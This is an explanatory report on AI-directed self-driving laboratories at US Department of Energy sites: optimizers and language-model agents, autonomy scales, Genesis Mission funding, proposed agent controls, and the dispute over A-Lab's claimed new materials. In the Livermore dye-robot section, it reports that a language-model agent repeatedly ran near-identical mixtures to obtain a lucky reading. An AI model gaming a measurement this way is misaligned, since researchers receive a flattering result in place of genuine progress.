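# Self-driving laboratories at US Department of Energy sites and hazard controls on AI-directed experiments

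## What is a self-driving laboratory?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines carry them out, and the results shape the next choice. Most of these laboratories work in chemistry, materials science or biology, where there are far more possible combinations of ingredients and conditions than anyone could test. The idea is older than the present wave of AI. In the 2000s, a robot called Adam formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) credits Adam's successor Eve, a drug-screening robot, with the design that later self-driving laboratories follow. King helped to build both robots, so he is partly crediting his own work.

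Several of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, large research centers whose work ranges from basic physics to nuclear weapons, now run self-driving laboratories or are building them. The Department of Energy (DOE) funds the national laboratories and sets their rules, but it runs only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with its own federal staff. A contractor, which may be a university, a company or a nonprofit, operates each of the other sixteen and employs its staff. UChicago Argonne, LLC operates Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, according to a notice in *Cross-Platform Benchmark of Neural 3D Reconstruction for Autonomous Laboratory Robots* (2026). Battelle, a nonprofit, operates Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Washington State, according to PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026). A chemist at either laboratory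 works for the contractor, and DOE's safety rules apply to that chemist largely through the contract.

### Once round the loop

Researchers usually describe a self-driving laboratory's work as a loop of four steps: design, make, test and analyze. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a very simple self-driving laboratory at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its task is to mix red, yellow and blue food coloring with water until the mixture absorbs light the same way as a target sample.

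In the design step, software proposes volumes for the three dyes and the water, which must total 250 microliters (about five drops). A robot arm then makes the mixture by pipetting the liquids into one small well of a plastic plate. For the test, an instrument measures how strongly the mixture absorbs light at three wavelengths. In the analysis, software compares the three readings with the target and adds the result to its record, which it uses to propose the next mixture. Each cycle takes a little under five minutes, nearly all of it spent pipetting and measuring. The software needs less than 20 seconds.

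In this field, a campaign is a series of experiments run toward one objective within one set of approved limits. The Livermore system completed six campaigns of 48 turns, each lasting about four hours, without human intervention. Outside the loop, people prepared the dyes from grocery-store coloring, made the three target mixtures, fixed the total volume and chose the number of turns. Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that claims of a "closed loop" with no human intervention often leave out restocking and maintenance. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee also assigns its scientists to interpret results and guide research priorities.

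### Automation and autonomy

A self-driving laboratory combines automation, in which machines carry out a plan without manual work, with autonomy, in which software chooses the plan or changes it in light of results. A robot that pipettes all night to a fixed plan is automated but not autonomous. Maxim Ziatdinov, a scientist at PNNL, says, "Robots give you automation, but AI gives you autonomy." Canty, Koscher and colleagues (2023) write in *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* that an automated system needs exact instructions, while an autonomous system can start from a goal.

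A laboratory can have automation with little autonomy, or the reverse. In high-throughput experimentation, robots may test thousands of samples, but human experts often design the whole set beforehand, as Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023) note in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*. In other cases, an algorithm picks each experiment and a person carries it out at the bench. A self-driving laboratory needs both automation and autonomy, and two different kinds of software can provide the autonomy.

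### Optimizers

The traditional decision-maker is an optimizer, a program that searches for the best settings within a space that people have defined. In *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) make defining that space the first step of any project. Researchers decide which settings may vary, what limits apply (including safety rules) and what to maximize or minimize. In *The rise of self-driving labs in chemical and materials sciences*, Abolhasani and Kumacheva (2023) likewise describe a human operator who defines the campaign's objective and can restrict the ranges of temperature, pressure and concentration.

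Bayesian optimization, the standard method, has two parts. One is a surrogate model, a statistical stand-in for the experiment. For every untested setting it gives a predicted result, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which rests on the assumption that similar settings give similar results, so σ is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. The other part is an acquisition function, a formula that scores each candidate for the next experiment. A common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, with any worse result counted as zero. Rutgers' *Chemical Design with Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a university lecture, gives the formula as

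EI = (μ − f_best) · Φ(Z) + σ · φ(Z), where Z = (μ − f_best) / σ.

Here f_best is the best result so far, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard bell curve.

An invented example shows the formula at work. A chemist wants the temperature between 40 and 100 °C that gives the highest yield of some reaction. The robot has tried 50, 60 and 70 °C and obtained yields of 40, 52 and 60 percent, so f_best is 60. Suppose the surrogate model then gives these predictions for three candidates:

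| Candidate | Predicted yield, μ | Uncertainty, σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 °C | 61 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 85 °C | 58 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 100 °C | 45 | 12 | 0.6 |

For 85 °C, Z is (58 − 60) / 8 = −0.25, which makes Φ about 0.40 and φ about 0.39. The score is −2 × 0.40 + 8 × 0.39, or about 2.3, the highest of the three. So the optimizer picks 85 °C even though the model predicts a slightly worse yield there than the chemist already has. The chance of an improvement at 85 °C is only about 40 percent, but it could be large, whereas the likely improvement at 72 °C would be tiny. If the robot gets a yield of 66 percent, f_best rises to 66 and the search probably stays nearby. If it gets 50, the model lowers its predictions around 85 °C and the search moves back toward 70 °C.

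Another acquisition function in the Rutgers lecture, the upper confidence bound, is μ + κσ, where the user sets κ. With κ at 1, the three candidates score 63, 66 and 57, and 85 °C again ranks first. With κ at 4, they score 69, 90 and 93, and the optimizer picks 100 °C, the hottest setting allowed. The user's choice of κ can therefore determine how strongly the optimizer favors uncertain candidates. However, no value of κ can make it propose 120 °C, because the chemist set the limit at 100 °C. Anyone assessing the worst this campaign could do can study the hottest permitted run before the experiments start.

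Real searches usually have more than one variable. In *Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers*, Xu, Zhang and Luo (2025) at the University of Notre Dame used an optimizer to adjust the concentrations of two salts so that a polymer dissolved in water would collapse out of solution at 26 °C. After 13 starting measurements, the first three mixtures the optimizer chose had collapse temperatures of 24.55, 25.76 and 26.08 °C. The lecture cites a much larger search, for a reaction with about 180,000 possible combinations of reagents and conditions. Bayesian optimization found a recipe with a 99 percent yield, compared with about 60 percent for the standard one.

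### Language-model agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by planning steps and calling tools such as instrument commands. King describes Coscientist, a 2023 system that connected language models to web search, equipment documentation, code execution and laboratory automation to design and perform chemistry tasks. With tools like these, an agent can read a paper, turn it into a procedure and send the procedure to the instruments, whereas an optimizer only returns values for the variables that people gave it.

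Qin and colleagues put the two side by side on the Livermore robot. For each of their three target colors they ran one campaign with Bayesian optimization and one with Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 in the optimizer's place. The agent matched the targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. The optimizer needed 21 and 34 for the first two and never matched the third. This is thin evidence that agents are better at the job. There was a single run per method and target, and the team had set the optimizer to spend its first 12 mixtures on random sampling, so the agent had matched two of the three targets before the optimizer had made a single considered choice. (Two of the five authors co-founded the company that makes the robot, which bears more on the paper's praise for the hardware than on this contest.)

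The agent had only two tools, one for running Python code in an isolated environment and one for proposing four volumes. Its instructions did not mention color. It fitted straight lines and several kinds of curve, changed methods partway through, and never used Bayesian optimization, although the software was available. Once the remaining error was down to measurement noise, it repeated near-identical mixtures to get a lucky reading, and in one campaign it ran simulations to find the best way to get one. This behavior would have been hard to specify in advance, but the experiment was physically unchanged, since every proposal still combined four harmless liquids totaling 250 microliters.

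A language model expands what can happen on the bench only through the tools it is given. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each experiment as a choice from a feasible set, meaning all the actions open to the software given what has happened so far. For the dye robot, that set is any four non-negative volumes that add up to 250. For an agent that writes its own procedures, it is every sequence of commands that the instruments will accept. With only 20 commands and ten-step procedures, there are about ten trillion sequences, not counting the settings within each step. Limits on quantity and temperature do not make all of them safe, because order matters too. Pouring concentrated acid into water is routine, but pouring the same amount of water into the same amount of acid can make it boil and spatter. Chen and colleagues warn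 that without independent checks, a language model's suggestions are prone to subtle violations of safety constraints, which someone reading the plan could miss.

A self-driving laboratory can change its procedure during a run without using a language model. The platform that Canty and colleagues built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discover dye-like molecules ran on ordinary programmed logic, yet it could add steps such as purification after a reaction had succeeded. They accept that the finished workflow may differ substantially from the one the designer proposed. The MIT software could only choose among changes that its programmers had foreseen. A language model allows a considerably wider range of changes because it can draw on any procedure in the literature and compose new ones.

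Designers can also narrow the list again. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent chose which samples of a chemical screen to measure and in what order, but it could not access the instrument directly or change the limits that researchers had approved. In *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control* (2026), the agent selects the kind of action, and fixed algorithms work out the coordinates and operate the microscope. Livermore may instead widen the list. As an extension, Qin and colleagues propose giving the agent the robot's own command interface so that it can write physical workflows itself.

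### A scale of autonomy

Several published scales rank laboratory autonomy, and they disagree. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) uses five levels that parallel those for self-driving cars and places A-Lab, Berkeley's robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, at level 4. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) places the same laboratory at level 5 and treats "self-driving laboratory" as another name for that level. On King's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, a system that closes the loop within a predefined question and experimental space reaches only level 3. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) ranks systems by who acts, so a language model that writes procedures for a human to carry out is at the lowest level, advisory, however good the procedures are.

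A single number also does not show which decisions the software has taken over. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, prefer to assess the whole system, including human decisions, so that a label does not obscure who is responsible for what. Four questions cover most of that assessment: who chooses the goal, the materials and the conditions, and who decides when to stop.

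| Arrangement | Goal | Materials | Conditions | Moment to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated screening of a fixed list | People | People | People | People (the list ends) |
| Livermore dye robot, with optimizer or agent | People | People | Software, within limits | People (48 mixtures) |
| Microscope agent | People | People | Software | Software can end with a partial conclusion |
| King's level 4, a research program | People set the broad aim, software the sub-questions | Software, from what people supply | Software | Software, between human review points |
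| King's level 5, open-ended | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The optimizer and the agent at Livermore are in the same row of the table because they had the same authority, even though they reasoned very differently. The change that matters most for safety is probably letting software choose the materials as well as the conditions. Software that only varies the temperature of a known mixture stays close to what someone has already examined, while software that picks a new ingredient may introduce a hazard that nobody has considered. Deciding when to stop can also require judgment. In the microscope experiment, the system recognized that it could not distinguish between two possible causes in the area it could scan. Counting samples would not reveal this kind of reason to end a run.

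A laboratory's level of autonomy does not measure its quality. King separates autonomy from capability, reliability and risk, and notes that a very capable system may run under close supervision for safety or legal reasons. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* applies this point to national facilities with many outside users, where a failure is expensive and every user's experiment is different. It calls full autonomy an unacceptable operational risk at these facilities and favors levels at which a person still supervises.

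## What do the national laboratories run, and how much does the AI decide?

Researchers have published detailed results from two DOE platforms, Polybot at Argonne and a light-steering experiment at Sandia National Laboratories. In both, people chose the goal and the range of possible experiments, and an optimizer chose the settings. Other national laboratories have described more ambitious systems, including some that propose their own hypotheses, but these are mostly prototypes or still under construction. The Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI, is now funding projects that would leave far more of the decisions to AI agents.

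### Polybot

Polybot makes thin films of plastics that conduct electricity, which manufacturers use in printed and wearable electronics. In *Autonomous platform for solution processing of electronic polymers*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it on PEDOT:PSS, a commercial polymer whose conductivity depends heavily on the recipe. The robot mixes the polymer with additives, spreads it with a blade over a small square of silicon, dries it, treats it with a solvent and measures the result. Each sample takes about 15 minutes.

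The team set two goals, high conductivity and few defects. They chose seven variables: the type and amount of additive, the solvent for the final treatment, and the speed and temperature of both coating steps. The limits on each variable came from earlier research and what the hardware could do, which left 933,120 possible recipes. The robot began with 30 recipes spread evenly across that range, and the software then chose 45 more, one at a time.

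The software used Bayesian optimization with an added random step. It ranked the untested recipes by expected improvement in conductivity, then worked down the list, accepting or rejecting each one at random. The chance of acceptance rose with the predicted coverage of the silicon but always stayed between 10 and 90 percent. This favored films without holes and kept the search from getting stuck near an early success. The robot made each recipe two to four times because measurements on uneven films vary a great deal. People had decided in advance to stop after two weeks, or once conductivity was reasonably high and no longer improving.

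The researchers then moved one of the three best recipes to larger equipment. A film of 100 square centimeters averaged more than 4,500 siemens per centimeter, among the highest conductivities for this polymer. The loop alone did not produce this figure, because the researchers replaced silicon with glass for the larger film and repeated the solvent rinse two more times. Wang and colleagues concede that the conductivity "may not be groundbreaking" and argue that the real achievement is efficiency, since Polybot tried only 75 of 933,120 possible recipes, or less than 0.01 percent. But that fraction overstates the efficiency, because many of the recipes differ by one small step in one setting and would probably give similar films. Comparing Polybot with a skilled chemist given the same two weeks would be a better test.

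Polybot's software chose only from two additives and eight solvent mixtures that people had already put on the rack. A safety reviewer could therefore check every ingredient before the campaign began.

### Steering light at Sandia

LEDs and lamps emit light in many directions, and concentrating it usually takes bulky lenses or reflectors. At Sandia in New Mexico, Desai, Addamane and colleagues tried to steer the light with a laser instead (*Self-driving lab discovers principles for steering spontaneous emission*, 2024). The surface of their chip consists of microscopic semiconductor structures that contain light-emitting dots. A programmable display projects a pattern of laser light onto the chip, and the pattern affects the direction in which the dots emit light.

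Each pattern is a curve of 3,840 values, far too many for an optimizer to adjust one by one. So the team first trained a generative model, a variational autoencoder, to turn four numbers into a complete curve. An optimizer then chose the four numbers, the display projected the pattern, and a detector measured the share of light that went toward a target angle. The system repeated each measurement ten times and gave the optimizer both the average and the noise. Desai and colleagues call their optimizer an "active learning agent," but the system did not use a language model.

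Within about 300 experiments, the optimizer found patterns that increased the share of light going toward the target by an average factor of 2.2 over the saw-tooth patterns researchers normally use. The "four-fold" improvement in the abstract is the best single case, a factor of 3.77 at an angle of 14.4 degrees. The abstract and the main text also give different figures for the highest share of light achieved, 77 percent in one and 67 percent in the other.

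The more interesting result came when the researchers looked at the winning patterns. They noticed that each one combined a grating, which deflects light, with a lens, which focuses it. A grating corresponds to a straight line, y = bx, and a lens to a parabola, y = ax². The winning curves had the form

y = ax² + bx,

whereas earlier methods had used only the bx term. The team then varied a and b directly and confirmed that certain combinations steer light well. A third program, an equation learner, turned the measurements into a formula. The software had found the patterns, and people recognized what they were.

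*AutoSciLab* (2024), which describes the general method, presents light steering as an "open-ended" problem. Nobody knew the answer, but the software's authority was narrow because people had chosen the goal and built the chip, and only a pattern of light changed between experiments.

### Platforms still taking shape

Oak Ridge's INTERSECT program is building software and data systems that several self-driving laboratories can share, so that their experiments and simulations work together. Oak Ridge describes a full loop in which AI models propose the conditions and pick the next experiment, but still calls these laboratories prototypes. Its researchers are also developing safeguards for data governance, cybersecurity and responsible use of AI.

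Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has the most ambitious target, which is for every experiment there to include some autonomy within five years. Its showcase is the Autonomy Studio, a workspace for robots, AI agents and virtual copies of equipment. PNNL says SciLink, an AI platform it developed, can also plan experiments, analyze the data and propose a new hypothesis. The laboratory intends to use SciLink in a self-driving laboratory that separates critical minerals such as lithium and cobalt from industrial waste. As of March 2026 the team was still assembling that laboratory, and the scientist in charge described a robot that carried samples to a microscope. The robot is useful automation, but it does not show that SciLink can run a separations campaign from hypothesis to result.

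The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in Colorado, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is at an earlier stage. *AI and Robotics Are Speeding Up Discovery* (Squires, 2026) describes two systems there, one for semiconductor films and one for catalytic nanocrystals. In the second, pumps and a robotic arm make the crystals, but scientists set the parameters and take over for the analysis. Squires writes that a closed loop in which people name a target and the platform designs its own experiments "could soon be possible." The laboratory has already cut some measurements from 60–90 minutes to 0.1–0.3 seconds, which speeds up measurement but does not give the AI more to decide. Squires calls the reduction roughly 1,000-fold, although the times imply a factor of at least 12,000.

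King did not rate these platforms, but King's definitions suggest where they belong:

| Platform | What the AI chooses | What people fix | Level on King's scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polybot | Ingredients from a stocked list, amounts, speeds, temperatures | Goals, variables, limits, stopping rule | 3 | Published campaign |
| Sandia light steering | Light patterns | Goal, chip, laser, maximum number of experiments | 3 | Published campaign |
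| Oak Ridge, INTERSECT | Conditions and next experiment | Research priorities | 3, by design | Prototypes |
| Pacific Northwest separations laboratory | Hypotheses, plans and conditions | Overall goal | 4, if it works as intended | Under assembly in March 2026 |
| NLR | Nothing yet | Parameters of each set of experiments | Below 3 | Working automation, closed loop planned |

The most autonomous system in the table is also the least finished, so experience with Polybot provides little evidence of how a DOE laboratory would cope with software that can change the research question as well as the experimental settings.

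### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with *Executive Order 14363*. The order directed DOE to build a national platform that combines supercomputers, scientific data and AI models with tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing." It also gave the secretary of energy 240 days to review which robotic laboratories and production facilities can carry out "AI-directed experimentation," and which technical and operational standards they need.

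The review was due on July 22, 2026. DOE does not appear to have published it, and the order does not require publication. In September 2026, it was not among the news and documents on the main page of the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). On the due date, DOE held a summit and released the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The review matters for safety because it is the only part of the order that covers what standards robotic laboratories need to operate. Elsewhere the order has detailed provisions on classified information, cybersecurity and user vetting, but it does not mention the physical safety of experiments. It does not waive any safety rules either, since DOE must carry it out "consistent with applicable law."

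The money has come in several rounds. DOE announced a first $320 million in December 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In March 2026 it opened a $293 million call for proposals, which drew more than 5,000 submissions. It selected 278 projects in July, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. AIP reports that DOE put more than $250 million of its own budget into the research awards. On October 8 DOE added 12 larger, second-phase awards worth $159 million, listed in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is now the department's usual term for AI.) Some of these announcements may cover the same money, so adding them up could count it twice.

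Self-driving laboratories are a small part of the program. Lawrence Livermore's July 2026 presentation, *National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, lists "AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories" as one of 21 topics in the call for proposals. Of the 13 first-phase projects that Berkeley Lab leads, two aim to run materials experiments in a closed loop. Most of the others use AI for tasks such as forecasting water supplies or modeling underground rock.

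### Agents that plan the experiments

One of those two Berkeley projects would change who makes the decisions at A-Lab. Berkeley Lab plans a team of specialized AI agents that draw on scientific papers, simulations and experimental data to propose hypotheses about materials, test them with A-Lab's robots and refine them. The lab says the system "could accelerate" scientific reasoning and discovery by a factor of 100, but this is a target that nobody has demonstrated. The stated purpose of a first-phase award is to test whether an approach like this speeds up research. If the agents work as planned, they will choose materials as well as conditions, which would move A-Lab toward level 4 on King's scale.

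A project at Carnegie Mellon University, with Argonne and Livermore as partners, would have AI agents program laboratory robots and instruments, which engineers normally have to do by hand. As described in the university's *Connecting Autonomous Laboratories to Speed Scientific Advancement*, the agents would test their instructions on digital twins, which are virtual copies of a laboratory, before running them on real equipment. These tests can catch a robot arm about to hit a shelf, but they will catch a dangerous chemical reaction only if the digital twin includes the chemistry, and one built to plan robot movements may not.

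The Livermore presentation also includes recommendations from a working meeting on Genesis agents. The first is to "earn autonomy": to start with tightly limited tasks and give an agent more freedom only when its record supports it. The recommendations sort tasks into four levels, from literature searches at level 1 to instruments and physical systems at level 4. (Unlike King's levels, these mostly measure what is at stake.) Level 4 tasks call for at least four controls:

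- a deterministic protocol, meaning a fixed procedure that runs the same way every time
- least privilege, so that the agent has access only to what the task requires
- independent telemetry, meaning measurements that do not pass through the agent
- a kill switch

The first control is hard to reconcile with agents that write their own robot instructions. One option is to let the agent write the procedure, test it, and then freeze it before the robot starts. That would prevent the agent from improvising during the run, which is part of the appeal of using agents. The controls are recommendations from a meeting and do not bind the contractors that operate the laboratories.

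### Four robotics testbeds

On the same day as the October awards, DOE chose four projects to develop robots for scientific laboratories. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) sets out what each one promises. (One of the 12 second-phase awards, an underground-reservoir project at the University of California, Irvine, is also called MAESTRO and has nothing to do with the robotics testbed.)

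| Testbed | Led by | Aim | Safety work promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | Argonne | Robot skills that improve with use and transfer between laboratories | "Safety mechanisms," and a robotics sandbox for trials |
| DART | Brookhaven | Finding out when robots are reliable and their results valid | A verified "failure atlas," and simulations meant to expose weaknesses |
| TRACE | Oak Ridge | Standard connections between robots, instruments, AI agents and computers | Safety testing at several levels of realism, and full records of each run |
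| SPIRE | SLAC, in California | Autonomy at large X-ray and electron facilities | None named specifically |

DART's promise is the most concrete: a catalog of the ways laboratory robots have failed. It would help anyone analyzing the hazards of a new robot. Brookhaven also plans to judge robots by the physical and scientific outcome as well as by whether they complete a movement. A robot can finish every step of closing a vial and still leave the cap crooked and the solvent evaporating.

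TRACE includes what DOE calls "typed capability contracts." These are presumably machine-readable statements of what each instrument can do and which inputs it accepts. If so, they could also include safety limits, though DOE has not said that they will. Software could then reject a request for 900 °C from a furnace approved for 700 °C.

Under current plans, software at SPIRE will have to make decisions on timescales from microseconds to hours. No person can approve a decision that takes a microsecond, so people will have to agree on limits for the fastest decisions before a run starts. DOE expects the four projects together to produce reusable "safety practices," along with software, training materials and benchmark tasks.

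### The first year and the dispute over money

The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026), released on November 24, 2026, the mission's first anniversary, lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners, and a first supercomputer. The list of national challenges had grown from 26 to 33. These figures measure how much has gone into the program. They do not show whether AI-directed experiments have found anything that ordinary research would have missed, and after one year it would be surprising if they did.

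The mission's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. The SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee's *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs*, a July 2026 presentation by advisers to DOE, includes a five-year plan for making magnets in the United States that aims for "75% autonomy for routine experimental cycles." This could mean either that three in four cycles run without a person or that software makes three in four decisions in every cycle. The two would be very different for safety, because a person would still take part in every cycle under the second arrangement.

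Critics say that other research is paying for Genesis. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, accused DOE of imposing a "Genesis tax" on its other research programs (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that Genesis takes no money from them because its AI tools are useful in every field, but the tools' usefulness doesn't show where the money came from. Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, also rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds, in an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

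The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 supports the critics. It proposed moving $1.2 billion from DOE's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research, to a new office for AI and quantum technology, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. It also proposed a 54 percent cut to biological and environmental research, which Wright defended as moving money to where it would have the most impact. The $1.2 billion transfer was the largest proposed diversion, but both chambers of Congress rejected it, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Whether the awards already made have left other programs with less is still in dispute.

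Gil told Wilkinson that the mission is "limited by funding." A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices in fiscal year 2027, but Congress has not passed a final bill. DOE and the national laboratories are operating at the previous year's funding levels under a temporary measure that expires on December 11, 2026.

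## Did Berkeley's A-Lab make new materials?

A-Lab, the robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, probably made most of the compounds its team now counts as successes, if a compound counts even when its atoms are less ordered than predicted. Nobody has shown that any of them was new to science.

On November 29, 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues announced in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 "novel compounds" in 17 days. Within six weeks, outside chemists argued that it had made no new compounds. In January 2026, *Nature* published a correction that changed the title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reduced the count to 36 and removed the claim that the compounds were new.

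### Choosing the targets

People chose the target compounds with the help of a program that searched the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures with computed properties. The team compared the results with a similar database from Google DeepMind.

A-Lab's targets had to be stable or nearly stable. A quantum-mechanical calculation estimates each crystal's energy at absolute zero. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. On a plot of energy against composition, the stable compounds form a boundary called the convex hull. The targets could lie no more than 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom above the hull, less than half the thermal energy at room temperature.

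The program dropped radioactive and very rare elements, along with mercury and arsenic, but not lead, which several targets contain. To find compounds that nobody had made, it kept only structures missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalog of known inorganic crystals. It also removed any formula that appeared in a handbook of known substances or in synthesis data from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, and calculations suggested that 146 of them would survive heating in air. The researchers picked 58 whose ingredients they could easily get.

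### Recipes and robots

For each target, A-Lab's software proposed up to five recipes based on published ones. In the supplement to the corrected article, Szymanski and colleagues describe the process for MgNi(PO₃)₄, a magnesium nickel phosphate. The first recipe combined the most common published sources of each element: magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and an ammonium phosphate. For the second, a model searched 28,598 known materials for a similar one with different ingredients and found a barium magnesium phosphate. The software copied that recipe but replaced the barium source with nickel oxide. It based three more recipes on less similar materials. Another model predicted a temperature for each recipe, and the team used the average, 900 °C, so that all five samples could share a furnace.

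A machine then weighed out the powders and mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls. Robot arms loaded the dried mixtures into one of four furnaces, which held them at the chosen temperature for four hours. After cooling, the robots ground each product and placed it in an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. People stocked the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with faults, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up.

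If no recipe turned more than half of the sample into the target, an algorithm called ARROWS3 proposed new ones. It is based on the assumption that solids usually react two at a time. It records which pairs react in each experiment, then avoids intermediate products that leave little energy to drive the final step. The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C the reactions stopped at two simpler phosphates, which would release only 8 meV per atom in forming the target. The algorithm then tried new pairings of the same kinds of ingredients. One formed a different intermediate, which left 77 meV per atom to drive the final step, and gave a product that was 75 percent target at 1,000 °C.

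ARROWS3 clearly learned from its failures in this case, but it accounted for only six of the 36 compounds in the corrected count. The other 30 came from the original literature-based recipes.

A revised recipe can also produce a compound nobody intended. Attempts to make BaGdCrFeO₆ started with chromium(III) oxide and yielded large amounts of barium chromate, which contains cancer-causing hexavalent chromium. Someone who checked only the ingredients and the target could have missed this hazard.

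### Reading the X-ray patterns

X-ray diffraction identifies crystalline substances from the pattern in which they scatter X-rays. The atoms in a crystal lie in evenly spaced layers, and a strong reflection appears only at angles where the waves from successive layers reinforce each other. Bragg's law gives those angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. Chemists plot the intensity against 2θ. The peaks' positions give the distances between layers, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain. A mixture produces the overlapping patterns of all its compounds.

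A-Lab used two programs to read these patterns. A neural network first named the compounds it recognized. It had learned the patterns of known compounds from structures in the ICSD, and the pattern of each target from the predicted structure. The second program carried out Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern that a proposed mixture should give and adjusts details, such as the proportions and the size of the crystal's repeating unit, until the calculation resembles the measurement. The usual score for the mismatch is

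R_wp = √[ Σ w(y_measured − y_calculated)² / Σ w(y_measured)² ],

where y is the intensity at each angle and w gives more weight to more precise readings. If the result was more than half target, A-Lab declared success and stopped.

The refinement program had little training for this job. It learned by trial and error to lower R_wp, using eight patterns from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃. The team then tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, but some of A-Lab's products probably contained three or four compounds. A low R_wp also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A missing peak can raise R_wp no more than slightly wrong peak shapes do, although an experienced chemist would treat the missing peak as much more serious.

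### The critique

By the team's original count, A-Lab tried 355 recipes and made 41 of its 58 targets, or 71 percent. People later reground or reheated some of the failed samples and made two more targets. The team also wrote in its 2023 article that, to its knowledge, nobody had previously reported making 52 of the 58 targets.

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon raised "very serious problems" on X, according to Chemistry World (2024). Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, then suggested that they work together on a fuller analysis. Their group posted it on January 8, 2024, and published the peer-reviewed version in March as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

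Leeman and colleagues examined all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new. They sorted the errors into four types and counted them in the 36 products that were more than half target compound by A-Lab's analysis. (These are not the same 36 compounds as in the later correction.) The A-Lab team had also counted the other seven as successes, although they contained less than half target compound.

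| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆ |
| The team fitted the pattern with a disordered structure instead of the predicted ordered one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄ |
| Nothing shows that the atoms have the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆ |
| The ICSD already lists the compound | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

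Many compounds had more than one problem, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. The critics accepted that A-Lab had made this compound and two others as predicted, a success rate of 3 in 58, or 5 percent. Other researchers had already reported all three.

A-Lab's calculated pattern for its Ba₂ZrSnO₆ sample fit poorly, missing several clear peaks. Leeman and colleagues could explain all the obvious peaks with four known substances. Two were unreacted ingredients, tin oxide and zirconium oxide. The third, BaSnO₃, made up 44 percent of the sample. The fourth, BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃, made up 21 percent. Doubling its formula gives the same composition as the target, but its tin and zirconium atoms are randomly arranged. So even on the critics' reading, A-Lab had made some of the target in disordered form.

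The critics did not have the raw data, so they reconstructed the X-ray patterns from published graphs. They do not claim their own fits are definitive. For many compounds, they matched the main peaks to known substances but did not carry out a full refinement. Their suggestions about what A-Lab really made are therefore less certain than their criticism of its fits, because the unexplained peaks are visible in the original graphs.

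### Order and disorder

The most common error involves compositional disorder, in which different elements share the same crystal sites at random instead of each occupying its own. Such disorder is widespread in inorganic materials and hard to simulate, because a standard calculation needs a definite atom at each site and cannot use one that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. The Materials Project therefore lists only ordered structures, even for materials that turn out to be disordered in the laboratory.

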